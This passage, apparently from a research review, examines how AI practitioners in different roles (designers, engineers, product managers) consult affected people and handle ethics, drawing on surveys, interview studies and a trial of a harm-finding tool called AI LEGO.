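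### How often companies consult people who aren't users

A company could make up for the limits of user research by consulting the other people its system affects. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who worked on AI in various roles, and interviewed ten of them, to find out whether companies do this. Most questions were about one specific system each respondent had worked on, so the answers are more informative than general opinions about consultation.

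Of the respondents, 32% said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. So at most about one in three of the respondents who recognised an effect on non-users had involved any of them, and for the general public it was at most one in seven. By comparison, 58% of all respondents had involved typical users.

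Kallina and colleagues also tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. They found no significant difference for users, non-users or the public, but their conclusion that being affected had no bearing on who was involved is too strong. Only about 14 respondents had involved non-users and about five had involved the public. These low totals are a firmer result than the tests, which could easily have missed a real difference with so few cases.

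The respondents consulted people mostly for commercial reasons. They wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), make the system more usable (48%) or fit it to customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected some power over the system. One interviewee had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, and found that managers would "do a bit" if there was bad press that could hurt the company's numbers.

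Consultation also tended to come late. Respondents mostly involved outsiders by having them test prototypes or try out the interface. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or affected non-users to decide a system's purpose, which managers or customers had usually already set. A motorist invited to comment on a finished taxi could say its headlights were too bright, but the decision to let the cars circle would have been made months before.

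Designers don't deserve most of the blame for this. Only 9% of respondents said that a UX researcher helped decide whom to consult, while 44% named the developers, 35% the top executives and 35% the company's lawyers. Some teams may not have had a UX researcher. Still, a designer who wants to interview displaced taxi drivers will often need someone else's permission.

The sample was not representative. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to respond, which would make consultation look more common than it is.

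### Do designers work without rules?

The Swedish contrast between engineers and designers implies that designers seldom settle ethical questions by looking up rules. Some designers describe themselves as working in situations the rules don't cover. Osys, in *An exploration of "doing" ethics in design practice*, an Open University article updated in May 2026, quotes a designer who said that the gaps between old compliance models were "big enough to drive a truck through" and that designers "try to fill in the gaps". A designer who can see those gaps must have some idea of what the rules require. According to Osys, designers often present ethical concerns as usability problems or business risks, because their organisations already value those. The article does not say how many designers Osys interviewed.

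Other designers follow rules deliberately. Chivukula, Hasib and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 technology practitioners for *Identity Claims that Underlie Ethical Awareness and Action* and identified eight ways they described themselves in relation to ethics, such as learner, educator and activist. One was "policy follower", which is close to the rule-based approach. People who described themselves this way included a software developer who had to produce documents for the US medical regulator, but also a UX researcher who cited legal limits on keeping personal data and a UX generalist who followed her company's policy on inclusion. A UX designer who saw herself as an educator gave her colleagues a lunchtime talk on data privacy and chose to start from the law. The researchers did not count how many people used each description, and one person could use several.

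The same interviews give the Swedish claim some support. UX practitioners connected ethics with what they knew about users' values, while developers connected it with their algorithms. The study's only product manager, who also had an engineering background, connected it with policies and described engineers as following procedures and reviews.

For *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) asked practitioners about IEEE 7001, an international engineering organisation's standard on how transparent autonomous systems should be. It sets levels of transparency for users, from 0 (little or none) to 5 (a continuous explanation that adapts to the user). In late 2021, when the standard was still a draft, they surveyed 40 people and interviewed 22 of them. Eighteen of the 22 used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see. Ten did not seem to know what an official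 standard was, or gave as an example the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is a law.

This is weak evidence that designers ignore rules, because Schor and colleagues used the standard's definition of "designer", which includes nearly everyone who builds or runs a system. Going by the job titles they gave, ten of the 22 interviewees were engineers, data scientists or computer scientists, five were UX designers, four were product managers and three were entrepreneurs. At most four of the 22 used standards, so at least six of the ten technical people did not. The three people quoted as not knowing what standards are, or not knowing any, were a computer scientist, an entrepreneur and a product manager.

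One of the most user-centred objections to the standard came from a software engineer with 30 years' experience. He complained that the standard did not specify "what kind of users they are" or what they might need to know. He also imagined a malicious colleague who followed its wording to the letter. The colleague could choose whichever true reason would cause the most offence when told to explain why the company had refused someone a loan.

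Schor and colleagues asked each interviewee to judge whether one level of transparency was appropriate for a realistic case, either a loan decision or video moderation. Four thought it was, 11 thought it was only under certain conditions, and seven thought it was not. Many wanted examples of what a transparent product looks like. So practitioners of any profession may neglect standards partly because they find them too vague to use.

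Designers do use rules, though less formal ones. Many of Schor and colleagues' interviewees relied on company guidelines or published advice on good UX. The Danish consultants had no set method for ethical questions, and one cited "gut feeling", but they also referred to data protection law and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Those goals deal with poverty and climate change, so a designer who takes them seriously will have to think about people who never use the product.

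The law may also influence which harms designers notice, as it seems to for engineers. In Schor and colleagues' survey, where most respondents worked in Europe, privacy was the risk people identified most often. But European privacy law can't be the whole explanation, because the American designers in Namer and Joines's survey also put privacy first, and the United States had no equivalent national law.

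Many designers would like more rules. Of the 96 designers in Namer and Joines's survey, 70 thought tools or checklists for identifying harm would help them, and 65 wanted ethical codes or guidelines. The Manchester researchers had criticised companies for leaving engineers' ethics to such tools and checkboxes. Three of the American designers warned that checklists could oversimplify ethical questions, but nine thought they were a useful place to start.

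Some designers write rules themselves. The UX team at Google Research says on the company's own website that it contributes to safety and inclusivity protocols, which set limits on how the company designs and releases AI. The team does not explain how much influence it has.

### Methods that bring in other people

User research is only one of design's methods. In value sensitive design, the team has to identify indirect stakeholders, and in participatory design, the people affected help make the decisions. The taxi designer could involve taxi drivers and motorists as well as passengers before the company decides what the cars should do between rides.

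The designer could also broaden the meaning of "user". Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which UX professionals deliberately widened who their companies counted as users. If the company agrees that a pedestrian crossing in front of a car counts as a user, the designer can spend part of the user research budget on pedestrians. It would be harder to argue that a taxi driver is a user of the car that replaces him.

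There is little evidence that AI companies often use these methods. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, 5% of respondents reported any method that involved the public. The researchers also describe an earlier study of practitioners chosen for their positive attitude to public participation, who knew what good practice looked like but rarely saw it at work. At the company that Wang and colleagues studied, one specialist said that "Responsible AI is participatory AI", but this was largely an aspiration. The designers there did involve outsiders, but mainly as prospective users.

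Academic projects involve outsiders more often but may not give them much power. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about systems developed with outside participants. In most of these projects, the participants could not influence the main aims.

Many methods for ethical design already exist. Namer and Joines mention an earlier review that found 63, although nearly half had appeared in scholarly journals that designers often have to pay to read. The designers in their own survey were short of time and had managers with other priorities, which free methods would not change.

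Participation also reveals some harms better than others. Taxi drivers know what losing their work would mean and can explain it to a designer in an hour. Motorists who will each lose 30 seconds can't tell her much, so she would learn more from a traffic model.

To encourage wider consultation, Kallina and colleagues suggest that the law should require companies to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed on the system's purpose with the communities it affects. Some companies would hold one meeting and file the minutes. But a designer who already wanted to talk to the taxi drivers could do so before anyone had decided what the cars were for, and count the time as compliance work.

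## Does profession explain the difference? A survey of 414 practitioners

A large survey can compare the differences between professions with the differences within them, which a handful of interviews can't. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited 276 through Prolific, a paid-research website, and 138 through online forums and social media. The invitation described a survey about AI practices and did not mention ethics, so people who care about ethics had no special reason to sign up. The researchers dropped 24 people whose written answers looked AI-generated.

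About three-quarters of the participants had experience developing AI. These participants rated their familiarity with nine ethics principles, such as privacy, fairness and environmental responsibility, and with eight laws and frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act. They also said how often they considered ethics principles in their work.

### What each role reported

The percentages below cover only people with experience of AI development who answered the question.

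| Role | People surveyed | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, architects and data scientists | 195 | To reduce bias, 60% evaluated the model's results and 49% used diverse training data |
| Managers and executives | 76 | 60% said their company trained employees in AI ethics, and 60% said it had ethics guidelines |
| Requirements analysts, who specify what a system must do | 54 | 56% always or often wrote ethics into the requirements, and 24% rarely or never did |
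| Testers and IT maintenance staff | 29 | To find bias, 67% checked results for vulnerable groups and 60% tested with diverse users |
| AI researchers | 26 | 64% took guidance from their institution's policies and 59% from their own judgement |
| Security and privacy specialists | 19 | 92% said their company used access controls, and 33% said it had them work with developers to find risks |
| Ethicists and legal staff | 5 | Too few to compare |
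| Other | 10 | No questions specific to their role |

Baldwin and colleagues gave each role its own questions, which could explain why the roles look very different. They asked developers how they reduce bias and security specialists how their company deals with security and privacy risks. Someone asked about security will naturally talk about passwords and encryption. Some groups were also tiny, with only 12 security specialists and 15 testers answering the questions summarised in the table.

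Practitioners in three roles answered the same question about whether their company assesses the ethical risks of its products. About 53% of the requirements analysts said yes, as did 64.5% of the developers and eight of the 13 testers. With so few analysts and testers, these figures are too close to show a difference between the roles.

The testers do technical work, but many of them try products out on diverse users, which is usually considered a designer's method. One manager sounded more like the software engineer who thought that nobody could hold a tool responsible. The manager said that the company builds what the client wants and "we cannot control the end usage". A researcher's answer showed how little a rule can achieve when people resent it. Asked about the ethics statements often required in research papers, the researcher replied, "Honestly I lie and alway repeat the same 2 sentences".

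The survey had no category for designers, so a UX designer would have had to choose "developer", "requirements analyst" or "other". There were probably few designers anyway, because the Prolific participants had to know common programming languages. The survey therefore can't test whether designers start from users, but it can test the more general idea that knowing someone's role tells you a lot about how they approach ethics.

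### Differences within roles and between them

To measure how much role matters, Baldwin and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in people's scores that comes from differences between groups:

intraclass correlation = variance between roles ÷ (variance between roles + variance within roles)

It is 0 if every role has the same average, and 1 if the roles differ but everyone in the same role gives the same answer.

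Suppose four engineers rate their familiarity with ethics principles at 2, 2, 4 and 4 out of 5, and four designers rate theirs at 3, 3, 5 and 5. The engineers average 3 and the designers average 4. Each person is one point from their group's average, so the variance within roles is 1. Each group's average is half a point from the overall average of 3.5, so the variance between roles is 0.5², or 0.25. The intraclass correlation is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so role accounts for 20% of the variation. Two of the engineers score higher than two of the designers, even though the designers average one point higher.

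In the survey, role accounted for only about 3% of the variation in familiarity with ethics principles (intraclass correlation 0.029). The rest was among people who had the same role. Role accounted for about 16% of the variation in how often people considered the principles at work (intraclass correlation 0.155).

If there were only two roles, equally large and with scores that follow a bell curve, we could compare one person picked at random from each. If role made no difference, the person from the first role would score higher half the time. With an intraclass correlation of 0.029, the person from the role with the higher average would score higher about 60% of the time, and with 0.155, about 73% of the time. So a company would learn very little from job titles about which of two employees understands AI ethics better.

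Both figures are rough because the researchers compared only six roles. They give no margins of error, but a standard approximation based on group sizes suggests that role could account for 0% to about 23% of the variation in familiarity, and about 5% to 55% of the variation in practice. The difference between the two figures could therefore be partly due to chance.

### Knowing the principles and using them

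If the difference is real, a plausible explanation is that testers and developers have different occasions to use the same knowledge. Both may have read the same guidelines, but a tester has to check every week whether the test data contain anyone's personal details, while a developer may go months without a task that raises the question.

Most people in every role said they considered ethics principles at least occasionally. The share was about 92% for testers, security specialists and managers, 90% for researchers and ethicists, 85% for developers and 75% for requirements analysts. The analysts' low share is surprising because Baldwin and colleagues describe managers and analysts as more proactive than others about building ethics into development.

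How often someone considers ethics is also a poor measure of how widely they think. Testers and security specialists were among the most likely to consider some principle, but paid less attention than other roles to principles besides privacy. A security specialist who thinks every day about protecting customers' data, but never about anyone else, would still get the top score for frequency.

The researchers call role a major predictor of whether people consider ethics in practice, and cite two analyses. The first, the model behind the 16% figure, offers some support, because adding role to a version that already accounted for familiarity with laws and frameworks raised the share of variation explained from 17% to 28%. The second, called LASSO, picks the few most useful predictors from a long list. It kept familiarity with ethics principles, a favourable view of regulation, and familiarity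 with a US executive order on AI, but not role. This result doesn't support the claim, although role may still matter, since LASSO discards weaker predictors by design and the analysis covered only 137 people.

Practitioners who knew the rules better also thought about ethics more often. People who scored one point higher on familiarity with laws and frameworks scored about a third of a point higher on how often they considered ethics principles. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who follow rules stop thinking for themselves. But the correlation could also arise because people who care about ethics read more of the rules, and some people may rate themselves highly on every question.

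Managers, not engineers, were the most familiar with the laws and frameworks, and testers and security specialists were the least familiar. But familiarity isn't the same as deference, since the interviews about privacy suggested that engineers can defer to rules they hardly know.

### Employer, country and gender

A clear difference between roles could still come from something other than profession, such as the employer. In the survey, employees of government bodies and research institutions were the most familiar with ethics principles. People at companies with five or fewer employees, or more than 100, were the least familiar. If a study recruited its engineers from start-ups and its designers from public agencies, the designers would probably seem better informed, whatever their training.

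Country may matter too. When Baldwin and colleagues asked developers how they reduce bias, 55% of those in Europe chose user feedback and repeated improvement. North American developers tended to prefer technical methods, and 47% chose regular data cleaning. They all had the same kind of job, but the Europeans' answers were more like those of designers. The comparison is based on roughly 40 Europeans and 70 North Americans, so the result could easily change with a larger sample.

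*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found similar influences. In the United States and Britain, practitioners often first learned of responsible AI through company policies and public debate. In Europe they often mentioned EU law, especially the General Data Protection Regulation, and in Australia the government's AI ethics principles. Norwegian practitioners stressed including users' voices in design, in line with their country's tradition of participatory design. A Norwegian engineer might therefore give an answer that an interviewer elsewhere would expect from a designer.

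Deng and colleagues report in their review that studies of European practitioners show consistently higher awareness, but in the survey, Europeans were on average the least familiar with every principle except privacy, where they matched the North Americans. Both findings could be right if Europeans have learned a great deal about privacy from their laws and much less about the other principles. People may also rate their knowledge more modestly once they learn from a long law how much there is to know.

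The year of an interview can matter as much as the country. According to the review, studies published from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, while more recent studies find much greater awareness. In one of the studies reviewed, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Differences between the Finnish developers interviewed in 2019 and the UX designers interviewed in 2022 may therefore reflect the period as well as the profession.

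Familiarity with the ethics principles was more clearly linked to gender than to role. Women in the survey were more familiar than men with every principle and said they considered the principles more often. Baldwin and colleagues tested five background factors: gender, role, location, company type and company size. After they corrected for the number of tests they had run, only gender still had a statistically significant link with overall familiarity.

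A difference between women and men could look like a difference between professions. Suppose that women make up 60% of a company's designers and 25% of its engineers. Suppose also that 70% of women and 40% of men mention people who don't use the product, whatever their profession. Then 58% of the designers will mention them (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40%), compared with 47.5% of the engineers (0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 40%). An interviewer could easily conclude that designers think more about people who don't use the product, even though profession makes no difference in this example.

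Researchers have seldom used methods that could rule out such explanations. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments. The samples were also concentrated in a few countries, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

### Practitioners and the public

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI practitioners, online crowdworkers and a representative sample of Americans to see whether practitioners as a whole have different values from everyone else. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 516 members of the public and 140 practitioners, most of whom had answered an open call on Twitter. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the public's views in particular may have changed since.

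Participants chose the five most important values for AI from a list of 12. Safety was the most common choice among the public, 76% of whom chose it. Practitioners were less likely than the public to choose safety or performance, and more likely to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. But when rating values for specific systems, such as one that predicts who will repay a loan, practitioners generally gave lower ratings than the public.

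Jakesch and colleagues then estimated how much of this difference came from who becomes a practitioner. Women and Black respondents tended to rate the values as more important, but women made up 40% of the practitioners, compared with 52% of the public, and Black respondents made up 2.2%, compared with 15%. These demographic differences accounted for about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, which accounted for roughly 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. Most of the gap remained unexplained in both cases, so something about the work or the training could still be responsible.

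The researchers also asked everyone how familiar they were with machine learning and with UX research. Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference to the ratings. People familiar with UX research rated most of the values higher, which seems to support the view that a design background broadens people's concerns, but the differences were small, around 0.05 compared with typical ratings of about 0.8. They also rated performance as more important, so they may have been more inclined to rate anything as important. Many of the people in this analysis were members of the public, who may have had little to do with building AI.

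The survey also doesn't show who thinks about external effects. Sustainability was on the list of 12 values, but participants rated only seven of them for specific systems, and sustainability wasn't one of the seven.

### Does engineering training make people care less?

Training could explain a difference between professions if people change while they are studying. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech (2014) followed 326 engineering students at four American colleges from their first year until 18 months after graduation. She asked how important they considered professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. She also measured their general social consciousness, including how much they wanted to help others in need.

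The students' concern for public welfare fell during their degrees and did not recover among those who went on to work as engineers. Because Cech measured the same students repeatedly, the fall can't simply be due to concerned students dropping out. She blames a culture in which students learn that social questions are not part of "real" engineering, that technical skills are worth more than social ones, and that people succeed or fail on merit. Someone who absorbs these beliefs may well come to see users' needs as another department's responsibility.

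Students who said their programme emphasised ethical and social issues showed more concern later on. That suggests the decline isn't inevitable, though students who already cared may have been more likely to notice such an emphasis. Cech studied only engineering students, so without a comparison group of design students we can't tell how much of the decline is specific to engineering. Students on other courses may also become less idealistic as they near graduation and have to support themselves. More than half of her sample attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is not a typical college. *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern* (2025) describes a plan to test whether the same decline occurs at California State University, where many students come from low-income families.

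Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Learning to prioritize the public good*, Cech and Finelli (2024) analysed the survey of more than 500 working engineers that linked ethics training with noticing and acting on problems. They found that the link was clearest for engineers who had learned about public welfare in their engineering classes. These engineers were also more likely to understand their responsibilities. Training elsewhere in college, at work or through a professional society was associated with much smaller differences. Nearly a third of the engineers said they had never had any training of this kind.

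This pattern is some evidence against the idea that the trained engineers simply cared more to begin with. If that were the whole explanation, engineers trained through a professional society should have stood out just as much, since they presumably chose that training. But engineers who care about ethics may be better at remembering an ethics lesson from 15 years ago, which would make those lessons seem more effective than they were.

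Many future engineers seem to be aware of AI's risks but unsure what to do about them. In an article republished by Stuff, Goldenkoff and Cech describe interviewing more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. Most recognised that AI could do harm, and one mentioned its greenhouse gas emissions. But when asked whether they felt equipped to respond to an unethical situation, students often said no. About a third seemed indifferent to ethics training. One thought that an engineer's "responsibility is just to create that thing" and explain how to use it, and that misuse was not the engineer's concern. This student had reached much the same view as some working engineers without pressure from an employer, although courses and internships may have passed on an employer's attitudes.

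### Who stays in engineering

Professions can also differ because different people choose them or stay in them. Bielefeldt (2017), in *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, examined whether engineering loses the students who most want to help society. She surveyed new engineering students at a large American university and later checked whether they were still studying engineering. She classed about the top quarter as having a strong sense of social responsibility.

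| Year of entry | Left engineering: strong sense of social responsibility | Left engineering: other students |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 45% of 33 | 28% of 89 |
| 2012 | 44% of 16 | 34% of 41 |
| 2014 | 39% of 44 | 34% of 113 |
| 2015 | 23% of 35 | 28% of 90 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the pattern reverses in the last group. For all four years combined, the figures are about 37% for the socially motivated students and 31% for the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Bielefeldt had less time to follow the students who started in 2014 and 2015, so more of them may have left later.

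She also describes an earlier interview study that found a much bigger difference. Ten of its 34 students had chosen engineering largely to help disadvantaged people. Seven of those ten left within three years, compared with four of the other 24. The researchers interviewed nine of the students who had left. Social responsibility was a main reason for four of them, but none left solely because engineering offered too few chances to help. They also mentioned dull courses, unsupportive teachers and a lack of choice.

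If such students leave, the remaining engineers will seem less interested in society even if their engineering courses never change anyone's mind. A company might then do better to change how it recruits than to send its engineers on an ethics course.

### Eight engineers and eight theologians

Giving people from different professions the same task is a more direct way to compare how they reason. Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* with eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation and eight theologians who knew little about computing. The theologians were experts in Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society.

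Each participant read a handout explaining six principles of this teaching, including solidarity, concern for the poor and care of the natural world. They also received descriptions of 12 design features, seven for social media and five for chatbots. For example, one feature let people see and change the reasons an app recommends things to them, and another made chatbots seem less human. Participants chose which features they would use to put each principle into practice, and explained why.

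The two groups often gave similar answers. Where they differed, it was usually because the theologians saw more in the principle, not because the engineers had misunderstood it. For example, all eight theologians thought the principle of human dignity called for recommendations that people can understand and control, but only three engineers agreed. The theologians often justified this by saying that people should have control over their own lives, an idea that didn't appear on the handout. The engineers usually picked up the ideas that the handout did mention.

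The researchers compared the groups on 72 combinations of principle and feature and found a statistically significant difference in three, which could have occurred by chance. The theologians' tendency to choose more features was more consistent, but it may have had little to do with moral insight. One engineer, thinking about what a team could build, explained that a developer can follow only one or two such features, "otherwise you're going to do it poorly".

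Conwill and colleagues also interviewed a historian of Catholic Social Teaching, whom they had mistaken for a theologian. She seemed to understand the principles much as the theologians did, but for almost every principle she chose no features. She explained afterwards that historians learn to interpret a text in its original context, whereas theologians are more comfortable applying it to new situations. So two experts who agree about what a principle means may still disagree about what counts as applying it. An engineer and a designer who both value transparency could disagree for the same reason about whether a log file provides it.

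The engineers did well on external effects when prompted with a relevant principle. When considering care of the natural world, all eight engineers and all eight theologians talked about reducing consumption of technology or the resources it uses. Six engineers and all eight theologians chose a feature that saves energy by reducing the amount of text a chatbot processes. If these engineers had seemed uninterested in emissions in an ordinary interview, it might have been because the interviewer hadn't asked about the subject.

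The study can't isolate the effect of profession, because the researchers deliberately chose groups that differed in religion and in their knowledge of the principles. The theologians were also older (35 to 61, versus 29 to 34 for the engineers), and the study included no designers. Still, if a page of explanation brings engineers' answers most of the way to those of people who have studied a set of values for decades, the differences between engineers and designers may be fairly easy to reduce.

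### Separating training, selection and the job

To find out why engineers and designers differ, researchers would have to start before people choose a profession. They could recruit applicants for engineering and design degrees and show them descriptions of AI products with ten known harms hidden in them, including some that affect people who never use the product. They could repeat the test with new products at graduation and after three years at work. The results might look like these invented averages.

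| | Harms found by engineers | Harms found by designers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the degree | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| At graduation | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| After three years at work | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

In this example, the designers end up finding three more harms than the engineers. The gap was already half a harm before the degrees began, so that part reflects who chose each degree. It grew by one harm during the degrees and by another one and a half at work.

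The researchers would also have to keep testing students who switched subjects. Otherwise, if the most perceptive engineering students switched, the average for engineers would drop and it would look as though the lectures had made them less perceptive.

This would still leave some doubt about the effect of work, because people choose their jobs and employers choose them. A designer who is already good at spotting harms, for example, may get a job doing that. An experiment could address this by changing people's work without changing their profession. A company could randomly assign half of its new engineers to spend a month watching people use its products, while the other half worked as usual. Both groups would then take the same test, marked by people who did not know who was in which group. Universities could test training in a similar way, by adding an ethics module to randomly chosen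 sections of a course.

Such experiments need far more people than most researchers have recruited. Suppose half of engineers would normally notice a particular harm, and spending a month with users raises that share to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the company would need about 390 engineers in each group. Few companies hire that many new engineers at once, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

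## Developers, product managers and designers looking for harms together

Most companies can put several professions on one team, though few can run a trial with hundreds of engineers. Larsson and Jönelid proposed workshops for mixed teams but did not test them, and Roberts and Zarrin advise companies to combine different kinds of reasoning. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test, trying out a web tool with 18 practitioners. The tool helps developers, product managers and designers look for harms in an AI system while it is still being planned.

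The researchers first interviewed eight other practitioners about working across professions. All eight thought that someone technical should draft the plan for an AI system, because other people misjudge what a model can do. Five said that problems arose when the plan then went to colleagues without a technical background. Some plans were too technical to follow, and two people without that background said they relied on developers to interpret plans for them. A designer who relies on a developer in this way can hardly object to a choice of data she doesn't know about.

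### How the tool works

Suppose a team is planning a system that listens for gunshots in a city and alerts the police, which is one of the examples Wu and colleagues used. With AI LEGO, the work goes like this:

1. The developer creates a block for each stage of development, such as defining the problem, collecting data, training the model and testing it. Each block has a prompt. The one for data asks where the recordings will come from and how the team will prepare them.
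2. The developer links the blocks into a diagram and shares it with the product manager and the designer.
3. The reviewers open the blocks one at a time and answer a checklist question about each. For the first block, the tool asks whether the problem is itself an ethical one to work on. For testing, it asks whether the measures of success are good enough.
4. When a reviewer writes down a concern, the tool attaches it to the block, so the developer can see which decision it is about.
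5. In the full version, reviewers can also create personas, which are short descriptions of people the system might affect. They can write these themselves or have GPT-4, a language model, suggest some. GPT-4 then writes what such a person might worry about, and the reviewer decides whether the worry points to a real harm.

Wu and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to create personas of people affected "directly or indirectly" by the problem, so a persona can be an indirect stakeholder. However, the example they print is a future user, a human resources manager who has 200 résumés to read for every vacancy and wants software to speed this up. Her simulated worries include bias against applicants with career gaps, but also missing good candidates, which is a problem for the employer.

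### What the reviewers found

Each of the six teams had one AI developer, one product manager and one designer. They all worked in the United States and did not know one another. The developer drafted plans for three systems, and the product manager and the designer then reviewed them separately, each on a video call with a researcher. They spent about 15 minutes on each system.

Each team used a different tool for each of its three systems: Google Docs with a table from Harms Modeling, Microsoft's published method for listing risks; AI LEGO with checklists only; and AI LEGO with checklists and personas. The order varied between teams, so practice or tiredness should not have favoured any one tool.

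| | Google Docs and risk table | AI LEGO with checklists | AI LEGO with checklists and personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of harms per reviewer | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Median likelihood of the harms (1 to 4) | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |

The differences in the number of harms were all statistically significant. Two of the researchers rated how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which tool the reviewer had used. Harms found with either version of AI LEGO were rated significantly more likely than those found with Google Docs. Severity ratings did not differ significantly, but with only 12 reviewers the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

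Wu and colleagues counted almost any weakness in a plan as a harm. One designer, for example, said an image generator might be bad at making company logos, which would disappoint a customer but probably not injure anyone. Because the count includes such minor problems, reviewers who list three times as many harms may not have prevented that much more damage.

The article prints a dozen harms as examples, including several to people who would never use the system. One designer worried that a faulty gunshot detector would cause innocent people to be mistaken for the shooter. Another thought the detector could invade privacy and worsen inequality in some neighbourhoods, which is an external effect if the residents aren't the ones paying for it. A product manager raised the risk of bias against job applicants. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the harms affected users and how many affected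 other people. None of the printed examples concerns emissions or lost jobs, although one designer said the personas had brought "labor markets" to mind.

The choice of systems probably made non-users easier to notice. Four of the five were tools for organisations such as police forces, employers and credit card issuers to monitor or judge other people. Anyone who asks what could go wrong with software that screens résumés will soon think of the applicants. Bus passengers stuck behind an empty self-driving taxi are harder to think of, because they are much further removed from the product's purpose.

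The study can't show whether engineers and designers notice different harms, because the developers only wrote plans. Wu and colleagues could have compared product managers with designers, but they give no breakdown by profession, and six people in each group would have been too few to show much. Judging by the study's schedule, the designer who thought of innocent suspects was using Google Docs at the time, so participants identified at least one serious harm to non-users without AI LEGO.

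### The tool and the mix of professions

The teams had the same mix of professions whichever tool they used, so the mix can't explain why they found more harms with AI LEGO. The study also can't show whether a mixed team finds more harms than three developers or three designers would, because Wu and colleagues included no single-profession teams. The members of each team never met, so the experiment tested whether a product manager or a designer, working alone, finds more harms in a stranger's plan when using AI LEGO.

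Reviewers often complained that the plans in Google Docs were full of jargon or badly organised, but none complained of this in AI LEGO. The rise from 1.9 harms to 3.7 may therefore come partly from clearer plans and partly from the checklists. The personas were probably responsible for the further rise from 3.7 to 5.6, because developers drafted both sets of plans in the same way. Some of the extra harms may have come from GPT-4, which a team of engineers could have used just as easily.

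To measure what mixing professions adds, researchers would have to compare how much reviewers' lists of harms overlap within a profession and between professions. Suppose two designers find six harms each, with four on both lists, so they find eight different harms together. If a designer and a product manager also find six each but have only two in common, they find ten. The product manager adds four harms to the designer's list, but a second designer would have added two, so only two are due to the mix. If both pairs' lists overlapped equally, mixing would add nothing. Wu and colleagues do not report the overlap.

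The study also ended before any developer had to respond to the reviewers. One product manager reported feeling like "an active partner in the responsible AI process", but nobody in the session had the chance to reject that manager's input. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed developers would cooperate, and they call for trials in real companies.

One developer's experience suggests that the questions may matter as much as the colleagues. Before any designer had seen the plan, the prompt about feedback had led this developer to consider asking the police and other public bodies as well as users.

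### Who decides when they disagree

The designer might want to test the gunshot detector on fireworks for another month while the developer thinks it is ready. In earlier research, engineers and ethics specialists tended to see the product manager as the gatekeeper who settles such disagreements. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers themselves, interviewing 25 in the United States and surveying 303 people in product management, mostly in the United States and Britain.

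The product managers tended to see themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior managers. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was handling ethics. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If the designer leaves the decision to the product manager, and the product manager leaves it to an executive who never hears about the fireworks, the company will release the detector without running the test, even though nobody rejected it.

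Product managers have a motive to play down their power, since people are harder to blame for decisions they didn't make. Smith and colleagues relied on what the managers said and did not watch them work. Google funded the research. A large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitation, though the researchers promised that the company would not see the data.

About 80% of those surveyed had adopted at least one responsible AI practice. These are some of the practices they reported:

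| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about a model's data and limitations | 38.3% |
| Testing for unfairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing, which means trying to make a system misbehave | 14.2% |

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by how much effort each practice takes and how likely it is to delay a release. A product manager can keep customers' data out of a chatbot without asking anyone's permission or delaying a release. Adversarial testing takes specialists, time and a senior manager's approval, and it may reveal a problem that delays the product. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The survey fits this explanation fairly well. Respondents whose companies offered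 clear incentives for responsible AI were more likely to follow most of the practices on the list, but not significantly more likely to protect privacy, which they could do anyway.

Training is an exception. It was the second most common practice, even though Smith and colleagues class it as high-resource because companies have to pay for it. It takes the product manager only a few hours and doesn't delay anything, so the demands on the person may matter more than the cost to the company.

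The low figure for adversarial testing is also less alarming than it looks, because the survey was open to people who merely used generative AI at work. About a quarter of respondents described their role as product marketing, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft advertisements has little reason to run adversarial tests on it.

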